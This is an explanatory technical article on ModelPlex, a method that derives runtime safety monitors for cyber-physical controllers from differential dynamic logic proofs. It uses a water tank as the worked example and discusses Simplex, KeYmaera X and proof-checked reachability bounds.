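# Runtime monitors derived from safety proofs of cyber-physical controllers, and what they can detect about an adversary

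## Why a proof about a model does not yet cover the real machine

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine or process controlled by software, such as a car with automatic braking or a water tank whose valves a computer opens and closes. Engineers who want more assurance than testing gives can write a mathematical model of the machine, its software and its surroundings, and prove that nothing the model can do is dangerous. Such a proof covers infinitely many situations, but it applies only to the model. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the machine as it operates and raises an alarm when some condition fails. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon University, derives monitors from the proved model, so that an alarm means the machine's behaviour no longer fits what the proof assumed. Some of those assumptions concern other agents,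 including hostile ones, and a monitor can detect that an assumption is false only if the violation affects the measurements.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates the gap between model and machine with a proved model of a bouncing ball. If someone renames the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car", the proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer. A better model of the car would help, but someone then has to argue that it fits the real car. If that argument relies on another model, someone has to justify that model too.

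### Hybrid programs and two kinds of statement

A model of such a machine has to combine the discrete steps of software with the continuous motion of water or vehicles, which differential equations describe. A hybrid program expresses both in notation much like ordinary code. It can set a variable to a given value (`x := e`) or to an arbitrary real number (`x := *`). It can run one part after another, choose freely between two parts (`∪`), or repeat a part any number of times, including zero (a star after the closing bracket). A differential equation with a condition, `x′ = e & Q`, lets x change at the rate e for any length of time during which Q stays true. A test, `?Q`, lets a run continue if Q is true and discards it otherwise.

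Because of the free choices, one hybrid program usually has many runs from the same starting point. Differential dynamic logic (dL) makes statements about these runs. For a hybrid program α and a condition P, the formula [α]P is true in a state if P holds at the end of every run of α from that state. The formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds at the end of at least one run. A safety claim typically has the form A → [α]P, which means "if A holds at the start, P holds after every run of α". Such a claim usually covers intermediate states too, because most hybrid programs can stop after any number of rounds and at any moment of the motion, as Platzer (2024) points out in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*. If a tank in such a program can overflow and then drain, the claim that it never overflows is false, because some run ends during the overflow. The two kinds of formula can also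 be combined. For example, [α]⟨β⟩P means that whatever α does, some run of β still leads to P, which can express that a recovery is always possible.

### The water tank

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain their method on a tank with water level x and maximum level m. A controller measures the level from time to time and adjusts an inflow valve and an outflow valve. Their model replaces the two valves by a single number, the net flow f, positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains:

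```
( f := *;  ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε);            // pick a permitted flow
  t := 0;                                    // restart the stopwatch
  { x′ = f,  t′ = 1  &  x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε } )*   // let the water move, then repeat
```

The first line is the controller. It picks an arbitrary flow, and the test then rejects any flow outside two limits. The lower limit reflects a drain pipe that carries at most one litre per second. The upper limit keeps the tank from overflowing. The room left in the tank is m − x, and the controller acts again after at most ε, so an inflow of (m − x)/ε held for that whole time fills the tank exactly to its maximum. The second line resets a stopwatch t. In the third line, the level changes at the rate f while the stopwatch runs, and the motion must end before the level drops below zero or the stopwatch passes ε. The star repeats these steps, and each repetition is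 one control cycle. With m = 1 and ε = 2 seconds, a level of 0.9 leaves room for an inflow of at most 0.05.

The safety claim is that if 0 ≤ x ≤ m and ε > 0 at the start, then 0 ≤ x ≤ m after every run. A run can have any number of control cycles, so the proof cannot check them one by one. It uses a loop invariant instead, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after each cycle, and implies safety. For the tank, 0 ≤ x ≤ m can serve as the invariant, and the only thing left to prove is that each cycle preserves it. Suppose a cycle begins at a level x between 0 and m. After t seconds the level is x + f·t. If f is zero or negative, the level has not risen, so it is still at most m. If f is positive, then f·t ≤ f·ε ≤ m − x, so the level is again at most m. The third line of the model rules out a negative level.

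KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, carries out such proofs by computer. Researchers have used it on ground robots, train control and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. Its rules break a claim about a program into claims about the program's parts. For example, the rule for a free choice turns a claim about all runs of α ∪ β into one claim about all runs of α and another about all runs of β. This eventually leaves only arithmetic over the real numbers, for which decision procedures exist, though their running time can grow doubly exponentially. Outside solvers (Mathematica or Z3) handle the arithmetic, and the user either trusts their results or, for formulas of moderate difficulty, checks them through separate certificates. According to Platzer, the part of the prover that must be correct for its proofs to be trusted has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. A mistake in the logic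 is therefore not the most likely reason for a proved machine to fail.

### Where the assumptions sit

The tank model is only three lines long, but nearly every symbol in it makes an assumption. The claim first assumes that the level is between 0 and m when the system starts. If sensors can measure the quantities involved, a monitor can easily check this and refuse to switch the machine on if the assumption is false. Platzer adds in the lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* that a starting condition can also be so strict that the machine never runs.

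Tests are harder to read, because one line can combine a requirement on the software with an assumption about the physical world. The upper limit on f is a requirement that a programmer can violate, while the −1 is an assumption about a pipe. The model also discards runs that fail a test, so if nothing can pass the test, no runs remain and "every run is safe" is trivially true.

Limits on the continuous motion work in the same way. Half of the tank's safety theorem, that the level never falls below zero, follows directly from the limit x ≥ 0 in the third line. This limit is harmless because the level in a real tank cannot be negative. But if the tank is empty and the controller picks a negative flow, no time can pass in the model, whereas a real controller can leave the drain open on an empty tank for an hour. The other limit, t ≤ ε, assumes that the controller runs at least once every ε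 seconds. If it runs late, the proof no longer covers it, even if every command it sends would have been acceptable on time.

The equation x′ = f also ignores the influence of the water level on the flow and any disturbance in the pipes, as Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge. A variable in a hybrid program changes only if the program specifies how, so the tank model assumes that m and ε stay constant.

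Arbitrary choices, by contrast, reduce what the model assumes. With `f := *`, the proof covers every filling strategy that satisfies the test. Other agents can be modeled the same way. If a car ahead may accelerate or brake, the model includes both options, and the rule for choices requires a safety proof for each. Including more options weakens the assumption but makes safety harder to prove. Any behavior outside the choice is assumed to be impossible. For example, a proof can assume that an opponent never exceeds a certain speed.

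When a real machine violates an assumption of its safety proof, the proof no longer shows that the machine is safe, though it may still be. In Platzer's bouncing ball example, the theorem says that a ball dropped from a height H never rises above H, and the simplest proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Every real ball does lose speed, but one that is simply dropped still stays below H. In the tank example, a controller that runs later than modeled may well flood the room. Both cases violate an assumption, and the proof alone can't distinguish the harmless violation from the dangerous one.

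No check against the model can detect that the safety condition omits something important, an error Platzer classes as a right answer to the wrong question. For example, if water temperature matters but the condition leaves it out, the machine can satisfy the proof and every monitor derived from it and still do harm.

### Why two obvious checks fail

Since the aim is to keep 0 ≤ x ≤ m true, the simplest monitor would test exactly that. The test would take little computation, but it couldn't prevent a spill because it would fail only after water had overflowed.

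Monitoring the loop invariant instead of the safety condition changes nothing for the tank, because the two are the same formula. They differ for a vehicle that must stop before a point m. A natural invariant there is that the vehicle can still brake in time, meaning that its stopping distance v²/2b is no more than the remaining distance m − x, where v is its speed, b its braking power and x its position. This is stricter than "the vehicle has not passed m", so a monitor for it raises the alarm earlier, but by then the vehicle can no longer brake in time. In general, the proof shows that a control cycle is safe if the invariant is true when the cycle begins. Once the invariant is false, the proof no longer guarantees the safety of any action, including the emergency one.

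Mitsch and Platzer raise a second, deeper objection. An invariant describes what stays true while the model runs, but it does not show whether the real machine moves as the model predicts. Suppose the tank with m = 1 and ε = 2 stands at 0.5, the commanded flow is zero, and a faulty valve lets in 0.05 per second. The level rises by 0.1 in each cycle, reaches the maximum after five cycles and passes it in the sixth. The invariant holds through the fifth cycle, so a monitor for it raises no alarm. But the measurements contradict the model after the first cycle, because the model predicted no change. To detect this, a monitor has to compare two successive states and check whether the model allows the step from one to the other.

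### Simplex, and what ModelPlex adds

The idea of guarding an untrusted controller is older than ModelPlex. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described a software architecture for introducing new control software while a plant keeps running, and applied it to a process that semiconductor makers use to deposit thin films. In Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the plant, and decision logic switches to a simple, trusted controller when the plant is close to becoming unsafe.

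Lui Sha, one of the inventors, explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. An engineer has a slow sorting routine with a proof of correctness and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast routine may rearrange the list but not alter its items, and a verified checker confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow routine does the job. The combination is always correct, even if a person does the fast routine's work. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated flight controller should stay within the range of conditions that a second controller, based on the much older control laws of the Boeing 747, can handle.

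A checker can inspect a sorted list as soon as it is finished, but a command to a valve or a rudder shows its effect only later. Simplex therefore rejects any command that might carry the system out of the region where the trusted controller can keep it stable, and gives every other command what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt". This check requires some prediction of the physics, and Mitsch and Platzer object that Simplex and related methods assume the physical system complies perfectly with its model. The objection applies less to *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018), which adds an uncertainty monitor to the decision logic and a more robust backup controller, and copes with a class of physical failures as well as software ones.

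ModelPlex keeps the layout of Simplex, with a monitor between controller and machine and a proved action in reserve, but it checks the physics as well as the commands. Proving beforehand that the real system only ever does what the model can do would require an exact description of the real system, which nobody has. Instead, ModelPlex repeatedly checks, while the machine runs, whether the model has at least one run that leads from the first of the last two measured states to the second. This is a ⟨α⟩ statement, the second kind of dL statement. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains how this check combines with the safety proof. The proof of A → [α]P shows that every state the model can reach from A is safe, and the monitor confirms that the model can reach the state just observed, so the proof covers that state. ModelPlex reduces the check to arithmetic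 on the measured values ahead of time, which leaves little to compute during operation.

Mitsch and Platzer tried this on a simulated tank with a control cycle of two seconds. Between the 12th and the 14th second they added a disturbance, so that the level followed x′ = f + 1/20 while the controller's commands stayed within the rules. A monitor that checked only the commands detected no violation. The monitor for the whole model detected the discrepancy at second 14, and the reserve action kept the tank from overflowing because the disturbance was small. If the extra inflow had been strong enough to fill the tank within those two seconds, the monitor would have raised the alarm only after the tank had overflowed.

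## How a monitor is derived from the proved model

The monitor that detected the disturbance in the simulated tank was a one-line formula of ordinary arithmetic. Mitsch and Platzer derived it by giving a theorem prover a statement about the tank model that it could not prove, then using the part left unproved as the monitor.

The statement is true if the model has a run from the prior state, measured at the start of a control cycle, to the posterior state, measured at its end.

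In dL, a state assigns a real number to every variable, and a hybrid program determines the set of all pairs (s, s′) for which some run starts in s and ends in s′. An assignment pairs each state with the one that differs from it only in the new value. A test pairs each state that satisfies its condition with itself. A differential equation pairs two states if a solution connects them and satisfies the attached condition throughout. Larger programs combine the pairs of their parts, and a loop has every pair that some finite number of repetitions can produce. Whether the model has a run from one measured state to another therefore always has a correct answer, but the set of pairs is infinite, so a program on board the machine can't search it and needs a formula instead.

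### From two measurements to a formula

From here on, α stands for one control cycle of the tank model and α* for the whole model, which repeats α any number of times. The model changes only the level x, the flow f and the stopwatch t. Mitsch and Platzer introduce a new variable for the posterior value of each, written x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺, and then write

```
⟨α*⟩ (x = x⁺  ∧  f = f⁺  ∧  t = t⁺)
```

or ⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺) for short. Evaluated in the prior state, the formula means that at least one run of the model ends with exactly the values that the sensors have just reported.

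A lemma connects this formula with the set of pairs. If a prior and a posterior state agree on every variable the program never changes, then the program has a run from the prior to the posterior state if and only if the formula is true in the prior state with the plus variables set to the posterior values.

Suppose the program has a run from the prior state to the posterior state. The plus variables do not occur in the program, so setting them beforehand does not affect the run. The run ends with x, f and t at their posterior values, which are the values stored in x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺, so the formula is true. Conversely, suppose the formula is true. Then some run from the prior state ends with x, f and t equal to the stored posterior values. The program never changes any other variable, and by assumption those variables have the same values in the prior and posterior states. The run therefore ends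 in the posterior state.

The assumption about unchanged variables is needed because a formula that compares only x, f and t would not reveal a change in m or ε between the two measurements. No run of the tank model can connect two states in which m or ε has different values.

### Why a run that passes every check is safe

The lemma leads to the main guarantee for model monitors. Suppose the prover has established the safety claim A → [α*]S. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the measured states, one per cycle, where s₀ satisfies the starting condition A and everything the model treats as constant stays constant. If the formula ⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺) is true for each pair of consecutive states, then sₙ satisfies the safety condition S.

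To prove this, it is enough to show that the model has a run from s₀ all the way to sₙ:

1. For n = 0 this is trivial, since a loop may repeat zero times.
2. Suppose the model has a run from s₀ to sₙ₋₁. The latest check succeeded, so by the lemma the model also has a run from sₙ₋₁ to sₙ.
3. One run of α* followed by another is again a run of α*, because the loop may repeat any number of times. So the model has a run from s₀ to sₙ.
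4. The safety claim covers every run that starts in a state satisfying A. Since s₀ is such a state, sₙ satisfies S.

The same argument works for each earlier sample, and also with the loop invariant in place of S. The monitor therefore needs to remember only one earlier state, since each successful check extends a chain that reaches back to the start.

If a check fails, the theorem stops applying, even if later checks succeed, until a measured state satisfies A. For the tank, that means a level between 0 and m. The theorem also covers only the moments of measurement. Water could rise above the edge and sink back within the two seconds between readings, and both readings could still fit the model. Mitsch and Platzer point out that any guarantee for the time between samples requires a limit on how far the real motion can deviate from the modeled motion, and their prediction monitor relies on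 such a limit.

Two corollaries cover variables that the model does not write. One allows an engineer to add a supposed constant that might change to the comparison, for example by including ε = ε⁺. Formally, this amounts to adding the assignment ε := ε to the model, which only adds ε to the variables the program writes. The other allows quantities unrelated to the safety claim, such as the water temperature, to change freely, provided the monitor compares every variable that occurs in the claim or in the monitor itself.

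The theorem also holds for any formula that implies ⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺), so the prover may replace the formula with a stricter one that is easier to evaluate. A proof of correctness guarantees that the monitor never accepts a step the model forbids, but the monitor may still raise needless alarms. For example, the formula "false" implies everything, so it counts as a correct monitor even though it would raise the alarm in every cycle. A good derivation therefore has to make the formula no stricter than necessary.

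### Deriving the tank's monitor

The formula ⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺) would already be a perfect monitor if a computer could evaluate it fast enough. Evaluating it directly would require trying different numbers of repetitions, flows and durations, and solving a differential equation for each. ModelPlex does this work in advance, using symbols in place of measurements.

The method, which Platzer describes as "turning provers upside down", gives the formula to the prover as if it were a theorem. The proof must fail, because most pairs of states are not connected by any run of the program. But during the attempt, each proof rule replaces part of the program with something simpler, until only arithmetic remains. The prover discards any conditions that are true for all values. The remaining conditions depend on the actual measurements, and together they form the monitor. If the measurements satisfy them,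 the missing parts of the proof are true for this particular step, and so is the formula.

For the tank, the prover starts from the goal below. The name `move` stands for the second and third lines of the model, which reset the stopwatch and let the water level change:

```
⟨( f := *;  ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε);  move )*⟩ (x = x⁺  ∧  f = f⁺  ∧  t = t⁺)
```

The prover replaces the loop α* with a single cycle α. This is valid because a run of one cycle is also a run of the loop, so ⟨α⟩P implies ⟨α*⟩P for any P. A proof about a loop ordinarily needs an argument that covers any number of repetitions, but a monitor avoids this by repeating the check in every cycle. The check is stricter than the original formula because it accepts only state changes that one cycle can produce. If the monitor misses a sample and compares states two cycles apart, it may raise an alarm even though the tank has followed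 the model throughout.

**The choice of flow.** A run with a given outcome exists if some flow leads to that outcome, so the prover replaces `f := *` with the quantifier ∃f ("there is an f such that").

**The test.** The condition of the test simply joins the formula:

```
∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  ⟨move⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺) )
```

**The differential equation.** Only `move` is left of the program. With a constant flow f, the level after T seconds is x + f·T, and the stopwatch, which starts at zero, shows T. The prover does not take this solution on trust. It proves separately that the expression has the right starting value and the right derivative. The motion can then reach the posterior state if some duration T works. The limits x ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε must be true at every moment s up to T (written ∀s), and the values at time T must match the measurements:

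```
∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  ∃T ≥ 0 (
       ∀s from 0 to T ( x + f·s ≥ 0  ∧  s ≤ ε )
       ∧  f = f⁺  ∧  x + f·T = x⁺  ∧  T = t⁺ ) )
```

The formula no longer contains a program, but it still has quantifiers over f, T and s, and a computer can't test every value. The quantifiers over f and T are easy to remove. The equations f = f⁺ and T = t⁺ determine the flow and the duration, so the prover substitutes f⁺ for f and t⁺ for T. The equations then become f⁺ = f⁺ and t⁺ = t⁺, which are always true and can be dropped.

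For ∀s the prover uses quantifier elimination, an algorithm that turns a formula of real arithmetic into an equivalent one without quantifiers. Here one can see the result without the algorithm. The level changes along a straight line, so it stays at or above zero throughout the cycle exactly if it does so at both ends. The stopwatch only increases, so it stays within ε exactly if its last value does. This gives the finished monitor:

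```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε   ∧   x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺   ∧   x ≥ 0   ∧   x⁺ ≥ 0   ∧   0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
```

Every step except the treatment of the loop replaced a formula with an equivalent one. The tank's monitor is therefore exact for single cycles, meaning it accepts two measured states if and only if one cycle of the model connects them.

### What each condition checks

The condition −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε comes from the controller's test. It compares the flow of the last cycle with the room left when the cycle began, so it uses the prior level x rather than x⁺.

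The equation x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ requires the level to have changed by exactly the flow times the elapsed time, as it does in the model. A leak or a sticking valve violates this condition even if every command was correct.

The conditions x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0 come from the limit on the motion, which must hold at both the beginning and the end. Mitsch and Platzer warn that people who write a monitor by hand easily forget to check it at the beginning.

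The monitor requires 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, where t⁺ is the stopwatch reading at the time of the measurement. The model resets the stopwatch with the assignment t := 0, but the stopwatch then runs during the motion, so t⁺ is the length of the cycle. Requiring t⁺ = 0 would therefore be a mistake. A reading above ε means that the controller ran too late.

The monitor doesn't need to check that x⁺ ≤ m, even though the purpose of the model is to prevent an overflow. If the prior level was at most m, the limits on the flow and the cycle length, together with the equation for the level, imply that the posterior level is also at most m. This argument also proved the loop invariant, and the monitor checks its premises instead of its conclusion.

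Suppose a tank has m = 10 and ε = 2, the previous level was 6, and water flows in at 0.5 for a two-second cycle. This flow is permitted because it is below the limit of (10 − 6)/2 = 2. The model predicts a level of 6 + 0.5 · 2 = 7. If the sensor reports 7.1, the equation does not hold and the monitor raises the alarm, even though the reported level is still 2.9 below m. Checking only the safety condition or the loop invariant would not have raised an alarm.

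A reading of 6.9 raises the same alarm, although the tank is further from overflowing than the model predicted. A flow of 2.5 violates the first condition regardless of the level. If the cycle takes 2.5 seconds and the level ends at 7.25, the equation holds, but the cycle exceeds the time limit.

The alarm at 7.1 has more than one possible cause. An extra inflow of 0.05 per second would produce that reading, and so would a sensor that reads 0.1 too high. A slow clock could also produce it, since at a flow of 0.5 the level reaches 7.1 after 2.2 seconds. Small errors in real sensors alone would violate an exact equation in nearly every cycle, so Mitsch and Platzer build tolerances into the model before they derive a monitor from it.

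### Expensive reasoning in advance, cheap checks during operation

Quantifier elimination can be extremely slow, but it runs once, before the controller is used, so it doesn't slow the controller. At runtime, the monitor only evaluates the resulting formula for given numbers, which takes one operation per symbol.

Rounding can make a false inequality appear true when a monitor is evaluated with floating-point numbers, the usual computer approximation of real numbers. Mitsch and Platzer therefore use interval arithmetic, which represents each value by a lower and an upper floating-point bound. The monitor accepts x ≤ m only if the upper bound for x is no greater than the lower bound for m, so rounding can cause an unnecessary alarm but can't hide a violation. An exact equation is hard to confirm this way, because both intervals would have to be the same single point. A usable monitor therefore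 needs some tolerance even with perfect sensors.

Mitsch and Platzer also prove that the derivation is certain to succeed for models that meet two conditions. Each cycle must consist of a controller followed by a motion, with no further loops inside it, and the differential equations must be solvable, meaning here that their solutions are polynomials in time, like x + f·t for the tank or x + v·t + a·t²/2 for a car with constant acceleration. For such models, it is decidable whether a given formula is a correct model monitor, and an algorithm can produce one. The results extend to controller monitors, and to prediction monitors if the assumed disturbance is a constant added to the modeled rate of change.

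Two proofs show that a monitor is computable. The first lists all formulas and tests each for correctness, which has little value as an algorithm because it might stop at the formula "false". The second shows that the procedure used for the tank cannot get stuck. It could get stuck only if the unfinished goal contained a loop, a differential equation or a quantifier. The first step removes the only loop, the solution rule handles every differential equation, and quantifier elimination removes any remaining quantifier. The argument fails for nested loops, because a nested loop can run any number of times within a single cycle and no general procedure finds the invariants needed to reason about it.

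### Sizes and times in 2016

The 2016 evaluation used the tank and several models from earlier safety proofs: adaptive cruise control, a system that makes cars respect variable speed limits, a ground robot that avoids obstacles, and the European Train Control System. Mitsch and Platzer compared an implementation in KeYmaera X with one in its predecessor, KeYmaera 3. They measured a monitor's size by counting the arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in its formula. The model monitor that KeYmaera X generated for the tank had 58 operators. The formula above uses only about 20, so the generated monitor contained some redundancy.

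Controller monitors, which check a command and leave out the motion, gave these results:

| Model | Operators, KeYmaera X | Operators, KeYmaera 3 | Derivation time, KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 20 | 0.3 s |
| Cruise control | 78 | 84 | 3.3 s |
| Ground robot | 108 | 121 | 23.4 s |
| Speed limit | 163 | 2,452 | 2.1 s |

The times are averages over 20 runs of the faster of two search methods on an ordinary 2.4 GHz processor. The slower method searched for the next applicable rule from scratch after each step and took 72.1 seconds for the robot.

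The large difference for the speed-limit model has to do with how the provers organise a proof. KeYmaera 3 split the attempt into branches, many of which ended with almost the same conditions. Mathematica then simplified the combined formula, but that simplification was unverified, so KeYmaera 3 had to check the result again. This check took more than 1,000 seconds for cruise control and for the robot. KeYmaera X rewrites the formula in place, keeps all conditions in one branch, and produces the monitor together with the proof that it is correct.

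The evaluation was less complete for model monitors. KeYmaera X, then still new, produced one only for the tank. KeYmaera 3 also produced monitors for cruise control (1,111 operators) and the speed-limit model (19,850 operators). A computer can evaluate even the largest formula quickly, but no engineer could read it to see what it checks.

### Equations without simple solutions

The table lists a controller monitor for the robot, but neither prover produced a model monitor for it, because the robot's differential equation has no polynomial solution. A controller monitor does not need such a solution, because it checks only the command and whether the motion could begin.

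The safety proof can also avoid solving the differential equation by using a differential invariant, a property that the motion preserves and that one can verify from the equation alone. Suppose a point moves according to x′ = y and y′ = −x. Its exact path involves sines and cosines, which quantifier elimination can't handle. But the derivative of x² + y² is 2xy − 2yx = 0, so x² + y² never changes and the point stays on a circle. If every point on that circle is safe, the proof is complete.

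The circle is enough for a safety proof, which has to exclude dangerous states, but it is not enough by itself for a model monitor. The monitor has to confirm that the motion can get from the prior state to the posterior state within the elapsed time, and the fact that both states lie on the same circle doesn't prove this. In 2016 Mitsch and Platzer left model monitors for such equations to future work.

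KeYmaera X has since added some of the missing features. According to its release notes, version 4.9.2 in December 2020 added automated help with proving that a motion eventually reaches a goal. Version 5, in August 2022, let users define functions such as the sine and the exponential through differential equations, and a June 2023 release added support in monitors for symbols whose meaning is fixed in this way. The developers' group, LS-Lab (2025), published version 5.1.2 in July 2025, which fixed two bugs and did not change the monitoring.

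The standard procedure for deriving a model monitor still solves the differential equation. KeYmaera X's programming documentation for monitors, *object ModelPlex extends ModelPlexTrait with Logging*, lists a variant that lets users supply their own proof procedure for the equation. It also describes two workarounds, which offer very different guarantees.

One function replaces the differential equation with the limits on the motion and the differential invariants from the safety proof. It returns the changed model and a procedure for proving it safe. For the circling point, the changed model would permit a jump to any point on the same circle, and its monitor would check (x⁺)² + (y⁺)² = x² + y². The safety guarantee still holds, because the original proof relied only on the point staying on the circle. But the monitor detects less, because a point that moves backwards or at twice the right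 speed passes the check as long as it stays on the circle.

Other functions use Euler's method, which approximates a curve by short straight pieces. The documentation calls one of these functions "not a proof" and labels a related step unsound. A monitor built with Euler's method may be useful in practice, but the theorem about safe runs does not apply to it.

### Proof-checked bounds on the motion

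*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, November 2026) suggests a way to keep more of the motion in the monitor's check. It covers differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides over a limited time. These equations often have no simple solution, but programs can compute a tube around the true one, consisting of a polynomial and an interval for the remaining error. The paper shows how to turn such a computation into a proof in dL.

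One of their examples is the equation x′ = x², for starting values z between 1 and 1.25 and times up to 1/8. They approximate the solution by z + z²·t, with an error of at most 1/8 either way, and the curves within this error form a tube around the approximation. To confirm that the tube contains the true solution, the check takes any curve inside it, substitutes the curve into the right-hand side of the equation, integrates over time and adds the starting value. The true solution is the one curve that this operation leaves unchanged. The operation turns every curve in the tube into one whose error lies between −0.047 and 0.082, which is well inside the tube. A theorem from analysis then implies that the true solution lies in the tube. For z = 1.25 and t = 1/8, the exact value is about 1.481 and the approximation gives 1.445.

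The axioms of dL do not include that theorem, so Qian and Platzer use a simpler principle. A solution that starts strictly inside the tube must touch the boundary before it can leave. It is therefore enough to show that a solution that has stayed within the tube, boundary included, is strictly inside it. They prove that this suffices for every tube that passes the test above with some margin, and that proofs for short periods can be chained to cover a longer one.

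A tube can be checked without trusting the program that computed it. Qian and Platzer extracted 17 results from three established tools, Ariadne, Flow* and JuliaReach, and passed them to a checker written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. The checker confirmed all eight results from Ariadne and rejected all nine from the other two. A correct tube can fail the test, but the rejections led Qian and Platzer to real errors in both tools. For x′ = x² with starting value 1, the solver behind JuliaReach returned bounds at time 1/8 that miss the exact value, 8/7, by about two millionths. Flow* declared a system safe even though it violates the stated safety condition.

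The paper does not deal with monitors, but its theorems describe where all solutions stay, as a safety proof requires. Its tubes could therefore replace the differential equation in a changed model, as the circle does. A control cycle suits the method because it lasts at most ε seconds, and a command that stays fixed during the cycle can be treated as one more variable. For x′ = x², the monitor would check that x⁺ differs from x + x²·t⁺ by at most 1/8. This check is plain arithmetic, and unlike the circle it depends on the elapsed time, so it would detect a motion that is much too fast or too slow. The safety proof would have to cover every state in the tube, not just the exact solution. A narrower tube adds fewer states, and practical tubes can be very narrow. In the first step of one benchmark, which is about 0.02 time units long, Ariadne's error intervals extend less than a hundred-millionth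 in either direction.

Checking such a tube belongs in the design phase. The Lean checker took between 16 seconds and half an hour for each result it confirmed. Qian and Platzer also built a checker inside KeYmaera X, where the proof could be used to derive a monitor, but it is far slower. On the easiest family of benchmarks, it took about eight minutes to check ten of at least 10,000 steps, and on most of the other families it did not finish one step in reasonable time.

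## Checking commands, predicting the next cycle and falling back

The model monitor checks a cycle only after it has ended. By the time it detects a bad command, the valves may have been carrying it out for ε seconds. ModelPlex therefore derives two more monitors, which run after the controller has computed a command and before the valves move.

Suppose a tank has a control cycle of two seconds. At second 2 the sensors report the level, and the model monitor compares this state with the one measured at second 0. The controller then chooses a flow. Before the command reaches the valves, the controller monitor checks whether the proved controller could have issued it. The prediction monitor checks whether the command keeps the tank safe until second 4, even if the water does not move exactly as modeled. If either check fails, the valves receive a proved fallback action instead of the controller's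 command. At second 4 the model monitor checks how the water actually moved.

### Checking a command before it takes effect

The controller monitor comes from the same formula as the model monitor, but without the motion. A differential equation in a hybrid program may run for any length of time, including zero. If the limits on the motion hold at the start, a motion of length zero is a valid run that changes nothing, so the prover can replace the whole motion with a check of those limits. Let `ctrl` stand for the part of the tank model that picks a flow and resets the stopwatch, and let H stand for the limits x ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε. The controller monitor is then

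```
⟨ctrl⟩ ( f = f⁺  ∧  t = t⁺  ∧  H )
```

where the plus variables hold the values after the controller has run and before any water has moved. The same proof steps as before turn this into arithmetic:

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε   ∧   t⁺ = 0   ∧   x ≥ 0
```

In this monitor t⁺ = 0 is right, because the controller has only just reset the stopwatch.

Suppose the loop invariant J from the safety proof holds in the measured state, as it must if every cycle so far has passed the model monitor. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the controller monitor then accepts the command, the proved controller has a run that issues exactly this command, J still holds after that run, and the model allows at least one motion from the resulting state. The safety proof has already shown that every control cycle of the model preserves J, so the next cycle is safe as long as the water follows its equation.

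This is true even if nobody has verified the controller that issued the command.

The motion that the theorem guarantees may have length zero, which matters when the tank is empty. If the controller then commands a flow of −0.5, the controller monitor accepts it, because the level is not below zero at the start. Two seconds later the level is still zero, but the model monitor's equation gives 0 − 0.5 · 2 = −1, so the monitor raises an alarm although nothing dangerous has happened. An engineer can prevent this by adding the condition f ≥ −x/ε to the controller's test, so that the controller never commands a flow that would drain more water than the tank holds.

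### Both monitors on the simulated tank

In their 2016 simulation, with m = 1 and a control cycle of two seconds, Mitsch and Platzer ran the model monitor at the start of each cycle and the controller monitor after each decision. The controller commanded the same inflow in each of the first three cycles. The first two commands were within the limit, but after four seconds the tank had too little room left for a third. The controller monitor rejected that command before the valves received it, and the fallback drained the tank. A model monitor alone would have detected the mistake one cycle later.

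The disturbance that only the model monitor detected came later in the same run, between seconds 12 and 14.

The article prints the inflow of the first three cycles as 5(m − x₀)/(2ε) = 5/2, where x₀ is the initial level. The results cannot have come from this value, because it is 2.5 times the limit for the first cycle and the monitor would have rejected it immediately. The inverted fraction, 2(m − x₀)/(5ε), would fit the rest of the account. A tank that starts empty would then fill at 0.2 per second and reach 0.4 after one cycle and 0.8 after two. At second 4 the limit would be 0.1, so the monitor would reject the third command.

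### Why a permitted command can still cause an overflow

If the tank is fuller than the simulated one, both monitors can work correctly and still not prevent an overflow. Take m = 10, ε = 2 and a level of 9. The largest permitted inflow is (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5. The controller chooses this value, and the controller monitor accepts it. If an extra 0.05 per second leaks in, the level after two seconds is 9 + 0.55 · 2 = 10.1. The tank is full after about 1.8 seconds, so it is already overflowing when the model monitor compares 10.1 with the predicted 10 and raises the first alarm.

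In slides from 2014, Mitsch and Platzer describe the controller monitor as making unverified software safe "in perfect environments". For realistic environments they add the prediction monitor, which needs one more number, the disturbance bound δ. This is the largest assumed difference between the real rate of change and the modeled one. For the tank, the disturbed motion is

```
{ f − δ ≤ x′ ≤ f + δ,  t′ = 1  &  x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
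```

and the prediction monitor adds a condition about it to the controller monitor:

```
⟨ctrl⟩ ( f = f⁺  ∧  t = t⁺  ∧  H  ∧  [disturbed motion] J )
```

The formula uses both kinds of dL statement. The ⟨ctrl⟩ part means the proved controller has some run that issues this command. The part in square brackets means J holds after every motion that could follow, for any disturbance within its bound.

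For the tank, the extra condition is easy to work out by hand. The disturbance may fluctuate during the cycle, but its average always lies between −δ and δ, so after t seconds the level is at most x + (f⁺ + δ)·t. If f⁺ + δ is positive, this is largest at the end of the cycle, when t = ε. The tank stays within its maximum if

```
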